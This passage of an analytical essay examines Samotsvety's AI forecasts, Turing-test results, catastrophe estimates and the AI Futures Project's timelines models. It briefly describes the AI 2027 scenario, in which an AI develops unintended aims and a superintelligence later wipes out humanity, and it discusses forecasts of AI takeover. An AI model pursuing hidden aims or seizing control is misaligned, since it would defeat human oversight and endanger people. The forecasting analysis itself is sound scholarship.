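AI systems have passed easier Turing tests. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), students and paid online participants chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted young person who used slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. Models also passed a 15-minute version. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finland, where the researchers expected the local language and culture to give the machine away. Judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

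Samotsvety's test is much harder than the American five-minute games, in which judges mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time. Jones and Bergen note that a model may have to feign ignorance to seem human, but against a well-informed person who can consult experts, it would have to show what it knows. No published trial appears to have met Samotsvety's conditions, so on a strict reading no model has passed the test as of December 2026.

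The spirit of the definition is harder to apply. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of its model GPT-6 Astra, "For me personally, I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. Outside researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

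If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, that will be only weak evidence against the 10% forecast, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen. The 31% forecast for 2030 now looks too low. By October 2025, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. On another Metaculus question, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), forecasters gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass the test set out in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor. Both tests differ from Samotsvety's, but they require far more than five minutes of small talk.

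### A million deaths within ten years

In October 2024 the group estimated the chances that various kinds of catastrophe would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Six members gave estimates for AI of 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. Samotsvety pooled these into 9.7%, this time without dropping the highest and lowest. Dropping them would have given 11%, and a plain average 17%. The group gave 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic.

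The 9.7% and the 25% from 2022 are forecasts of different events, so the 9.7% is not a revision of the 25%. A million people is about 0.01% of humanity, and an AI-designed weapon could kill that many without threatening civilisation. AI systems could also take control of the world without killing a million people in any one year.

Some of the disagreement was about which deaths to attribute to AI. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came and 20% if it didn't. This gives an overall 40% chance of a million deaths, assuming that wars fought with AI count. Another forecaster wasn't sure whether to count wars caused by AI. A third wavered between 0.2% and 20%.

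### Other forecasters' numbers

When Lifland published the 2022 survey, a reader pointed out that Metaculus forecasts implied a risk of 2–2.5%, about a tenth of Samotsvety's 25%. The Metaculus questions concerned catastrophes that kill a large share of the world's population, which an AI takeover need not do, so Samotsvety and Metaculus disagreed by less than a factor of ten.

Lifland gave Metaculus's AI forecasts little weight. The site's scoring encourages people to forecast quickly on many questions, anyone with an account can contribute, and he guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading Carlsmith's report. These are fair complaints, and a forecaster who underestimates the risk also loses no points if the world ends. But people who read a long report on AI risk are disproportionately those who were already worried about it. Samotsvety acknowledged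 in 2023 that its own forecasters might have selected themselves in this way.

Lifland was just as dismissive of surveys of AI researchers. He thought that most researchers did not see forecasting very powerful AI as part of their job, and that many had poor judgement about it. Researchers' answers can be inconsistent. In a 2023 survey, the median date for AI matching humans at every task was 2047, but the median date for full automation of human labour was 2116. Yagudin, however, said that a survey of language researchers had moved him somewhat towards later dates.

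A closer comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A follow-up survey defined AGI in almost the same words as the FTX Foundation had. The AGI forecasts below are from a write-up by the institute and Rose Hadshar.

| Forecast | Samotsvety | Superforecasters | AI experts |
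|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 32% by 2042 | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 |
| Disaster, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38%, existential catastrophe | 3%, extinction by 2200 | 7%, extinction by 2200 |
| Disaster by 2100 | 25%, takeover | 0.38%, extinction | 3%, extinction |

Later dates for AGI explain only part of the gap. Even when told to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put extinction by 2200 at 3%. The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe explains some of the rest. The tournament counted anything that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction, and several teams argued that killing people in remote places would be extremely hard. AI systems could take power without trying to kill them. But for this difference to explain all of the rest, the superforecasters would have to think permanent disempowerment about twelve times as likely as extinction.

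The tournament's forecasts also have problems. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Some participants complained of careless answers. Here too, effective altruism is associated with higher estimates. The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters, and 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

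More recent panels have moved closer to Samotsvety on timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the two answers gives roughly a 40% chance by those dates, still well below the 63% by 2050 that Samotsvety gave three years earlier for its Turing test.

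The panel may still be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But Samotsvety differs most from the superforecasters on how dangerous AGI would be, and faster progress doesn't settle that question.

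### Sempere's case for lower estimates

Sempere thought many people's estimates were too high. In January 2023 he published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, in which he criticized estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. His own estimate was about 10%, which was also well below the group's.

Sempere's first worry was about long arguments built on vague concepts. Catastrophe seemed to him to need several things to go wrong in turn, and methods that multiply the probabilities of such steps, like Carlsmith's, tend to give lower estimates. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had argued that those methods are biased because there are many separate routes to disaster. Sempere thought both views deserved some weight. He also pointed out that much of the case for doom predates modern AI and was developed with quite different machines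 in mind. An argument that unlimited intelligence would be dangerous doesn't establish when the danger starts, and milder dangers might appear early enough for people to adapt.

He was also suspicious of how the arguments had reached him. A small, clever community had spent years building the case for AI risk, and no comparable group had worked on the case against it. A Samotsvety member compared this to Christian apologetics, where people who find the subject absurd rarely spend years refuting it, so believers win most debates whether or not they are right. Sempere also pointed to social pressure. He noticed that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he had seen a rationality camp for teenagers isolate participants in a way that made them easier to persuade.

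The essay drew a long reply from a reader who thought the risk very high. The reader argued that the weakness of current systems was a reason to expect AGI later, but not to expect it to be safe, and that modern methods increased the risk because nobody understands what happens inside the systems they produce. The reader also argued that the field was old enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments, which is optimistic given how fast the technology was changing.

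Sempere's point about selection is a good reason not to be impressed merely because one side has an answer to everything, but it doesn't show how far to lower an estimate. Samotsvety reported discussing the same problem before its January update, and the group still moved towards earlier AGI. Another reader, who worked at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had already lowered their estimate to near 5% because of similar worries, so applying Sempere's arguments again would count them twice. Someone else asked why people who took these doubts seriously stopped at one in 20 instead of one in 1,000. Sempere doesn't explain in his essay why he stopped at 10% instead of going much lower.

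## What the founders did next

The three founders have since worked mostly on separate projects. Lifland joined the AI Futures Project, a research group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after a public break with OpenAI in 2024. Sempere started Sentinel, which watches for early signs of global catastrophe, and Yagudin runs Arb Research. Lifland's work most directly continues the group's AI forecasts, because he has spent years revising his own forecast on the same question and publishing his reasons.

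### The AI 2027 scenario

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay imagining how AI would develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it garbled in places but a basically reasonable history of the years that followed. The AI Futures Project set out to write a sequel to the essay. The same article calls Lifland a superforecaster, a title he does not hold.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In 2025 its AI agents are unreliable assistants. By early 2027 they can do all of the company's coding, and OpenBrain uses them to speed up research on their successors. By autumn it has an AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and its staff find evidence that the AI has aims they did not intend. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing China and by the end of 2027 has a superintelligence,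 an AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, which later wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down, rebuilds its systems so that people can supervise them, and reaches superintelligence later, with humans still in control.

Lifland was one of five authors. With the researcher Nikola Jurkovic, he also developed much of the forecast behind the schedule. The forecast estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI company's coding as well as its best engineers, but faster and more cheaply.

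The title *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion. When the scenario came out in April 2025, 2027 was close to the authors' most likely year, but Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Someone can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think the milestone will probably come after 2029, because the probabilities of the later years add up. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers compared the old most likely year with newer medians and so exaggerated how much later the authors' forecasts had become. That criticism is fair, but the project admits that it had not displayed its medians very prominently, and naming a scenario after a year makes the mistake more likely.

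In a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 50), Lifland agreed that the story's general shape matters more than its details, many of which were always unlikely.

### Lifland's changing dates

The project has also published a history of Lifland's median date for AGI, defined as Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Median for TED-AI | Lifland's reasons |
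|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Thought people interested in AI were biased towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, of mathematics and general knowledge |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Doesn't remember exactly; probably GPT-4 and other faster progress |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | At least partly, time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from a model; high scores on a test of AI research engineering |
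| April 2025 | 2031 | Further results from the model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The new model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding than expected |

Lifland's first five changes all went in the same direction, which is a warning sign by the martingale standard that Sempere applied to the nuclear forecasts. Lifland had some excuse, since AI improved faster than most people expected, and his later changes went in both directions. But his reason for the mid-2024 change fits poorly with his reasoning in 2021. In 2021 he discounted the views of people in the field because they were selected for expecting AGI early, and in mid-2024 he moved his date partly because he was spending time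 with them. Deferring to well-informed colleagues can be sensible, but it means that his forecast and theirs are not independent evidence.

His dates for coding have moved much less. In January 2026, his median for an Automated Coder (AC) was early 2032. AC is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding, and is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his AC median to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had kept improving quickly.

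### The first model and its critic

Samotsvety asked its members for probabilities and pooled the answers. The AI Futures Project instead asks each author for a range for each of a model's inputs, runs the model many times with values drawn from those ranges, and lets the author adjust the result. It reports each author's forecast separately. Readers can change an input and see how far the forecast date moves, which they couldn't do with Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover.

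The April 2025 forecast used two methods. One extended the trend in AI's "time horizon", the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of research-engineering tasks, and then how long it would take to close the gap between the benchmark and real work.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, published a long attack on both. A central objection concerned the assumption that the time horizon might grow faster than exponentially. In that version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

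T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

months, which stays below 10T however large n is. With T at five months, ten doublings take 33 months and twenty take 44. Infinitely many take 50, so the time horizon becomes infinite in just over four years. Ten extra doublings, a thousandfold difference in the task length AI must reach, delay the result by only 11 months. With steady exponential growth they would delay it by 50. The choice of curve therefore settles much of the answer before any data about current AI systems comes in, and titotal thought the authors had given little reason for choosing it. The critique also argued that the model fitted past progress poorly, that a graph the authors had shared did not show the model's actual curve, and that work this rough should not have carried so much authority.

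Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He acknowledged some mistakes and poor communication, promised to fix most of them, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He denied that the errors undermined the main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. He also defended publishing a model at that level of polish. He first wrote that the criticisms would not move the authors' median much, then added a note that they plausibly would. By July his median forecast for AGI had moved two years later, partly because of corrections to the model.

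titotal's objection to the choice of curve has held up well. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The new model still used time horizons, and in August 2026 its authors listed "huge weaknesses" in that method. People disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would curve upwards, and nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

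Lifland's own inputs show how much that second uncertainty matters. In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person a year. Lifland's figure was 125 years. In a reply to a reader, Lifland described replacing Kokotajlo's inputs with his own one at a time. Lengthening the current doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the AC forecast from June to October 2028, and then raising the required time horizon moved it to December 2029. Going from one year to 125 takes about seven doublings, which would add 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model added only 14 months because it assumes that the doublings get faster.

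### The August 2026 calculation

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1x means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1.

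In the simplest version, that gain doubles at a constant rate:

months until AC = D × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x now, a doubling time D of 5 months, and 20x at AC. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At 5 months each that is 21 months, and counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one input at a time has these effects:

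| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months until AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| AC needs 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is 1.5x now | 26 | October 2028 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift is 1.04x now | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The date is fairly insensitive to the uplift that AC requires, which is the main advantage over time horizons. It is much more sensitive to the doubling time, for which the evidence is thin. Staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later. The gain above 1x therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the first figure is a median among some of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a different survey. Employees may also overestimate how much the tools help them.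 Correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both suspected that the true figure was longer.

The 1.04x in the last row is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for current uplift. It comes from an experiment by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR thought the result was biased downwards because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

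Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because the same authors chose the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results first, but AI Futures Project discloses that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his uplift inputs. It also says the authors might have been subconsciously confirming what they already believed.

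Lifland's final median for AC was January 2030, against November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for their co-author Brendan Halstead. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Changing only Kokotajlo's doubling time, to between nine and ten months, would move the simple formula's result to January 2030.

Part of the gap comes from adjustments Lifland makes after running the full model. He moves AC later because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and because a shortage of good training data might slow progress. He made the same kind of adjustment in April 2025, when he chose 2030 for the superhuman coder although the model gave December 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks more right. He shortens the stretch between AC and TED-AI because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and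 the wider economy, which could speed up progress. In January 2026 the two adjustments made his AC date about a year and a half later than the model's, and his TED-AI date about a year and a half earlier.

These adjustments are the kind of judgement the tournament rewarded, and the first may turn out well. They also mean his published date is still partly an opinion about how far to trust the model. From August 2026, the forecasts also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not prove them wrong.

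### Grading the scenario

*AI 2027* makes enough specific predictions that readers can check it before 2027 ends. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A July note raised the estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they combined them. At 75% of that pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027.

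The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI does in practice. By the authors' own figures, uplift, the speedup AI gives to AI research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One author replied that the leading company's revenue, which was 80% of the prediction in February, had since overtaken it. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but the scenario's plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. The project attributes part of the shortfall in uplift to having overestimated it at the scenario's starting point.

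Some of the story's political events also didn't happen on time. In the story, the Chinese government had consolidated the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain had in the story. The authors graded their own work, which calls for some caution, but they published their misses along with their hits.

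### The November 2026 reversal

Three months after the August update, Lifland's forecast changed more than it had in the previous two years. METR had spent time inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect this large by November. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best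 human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. In April, Lifland's median for TED-AI was around mid-2033.

Lifland and his colleagues used several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7x figure, which gave a median of February 2027. This last result deserves less weight than the others, because so few runs matched that the model may well be wrong, and selecting those runs doesn't correct it. The team looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned readers that there might be errors.

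Outsiders also cannot fully check the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is speeding up but thinks the forecasters have gone too far. He argues that the METR report concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect AGI late mostly doubt the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything. That step may need data from other fields, which faster AI research would not supply. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. His first point seems right, and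 it applies much more to the 35–65% forecast for TED-AI than to the forecast for AI researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks much of it should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their progress in similar terms.

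The November update also calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, had already described what the same authors would like to happen. The project called it the "least bad plan" it knew of. Plan A's dates should not count as forecasts because it is a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a prediction and explicitly said it was not a recommendation.

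### Sentinel, Arb Research and the group today

Sempere's Sentinel stays closer to the short-range forecasting with which Samotsvety won the tournament. Its team, which includes other Samotsvety members, searches the news for events that could become a global catastrophe and estimates the probabilities of what might happen next. Many of its questions cover only weeks or months, so its forecasters can find out whether they were wrong much sooner than they could with a forecast of AI takeover by 2100.

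Yagudin's Arb Research does research for clients, some of it about forecasting. In 2022 he and his co-founder, Gavin Leech, reviewed the evidence that top forecasters beat subject experts. They found that the widely claimed 30% lead of superforecasters over US intelligence analysts came partly from a difference in how the two groups' forecasts were combined. Samotsvety's reputation benefits from the popular version of that claim, so Yagudin deserves credit for helping to correct it.

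Samotsvety still has a website and a list of members, but it does not appear to have published a pooled AI forecast since October 2024, when six members estimated the chance of AI killing a million people in a single year. Lifland's more recent dates are his own, and the group has not endorsed them.
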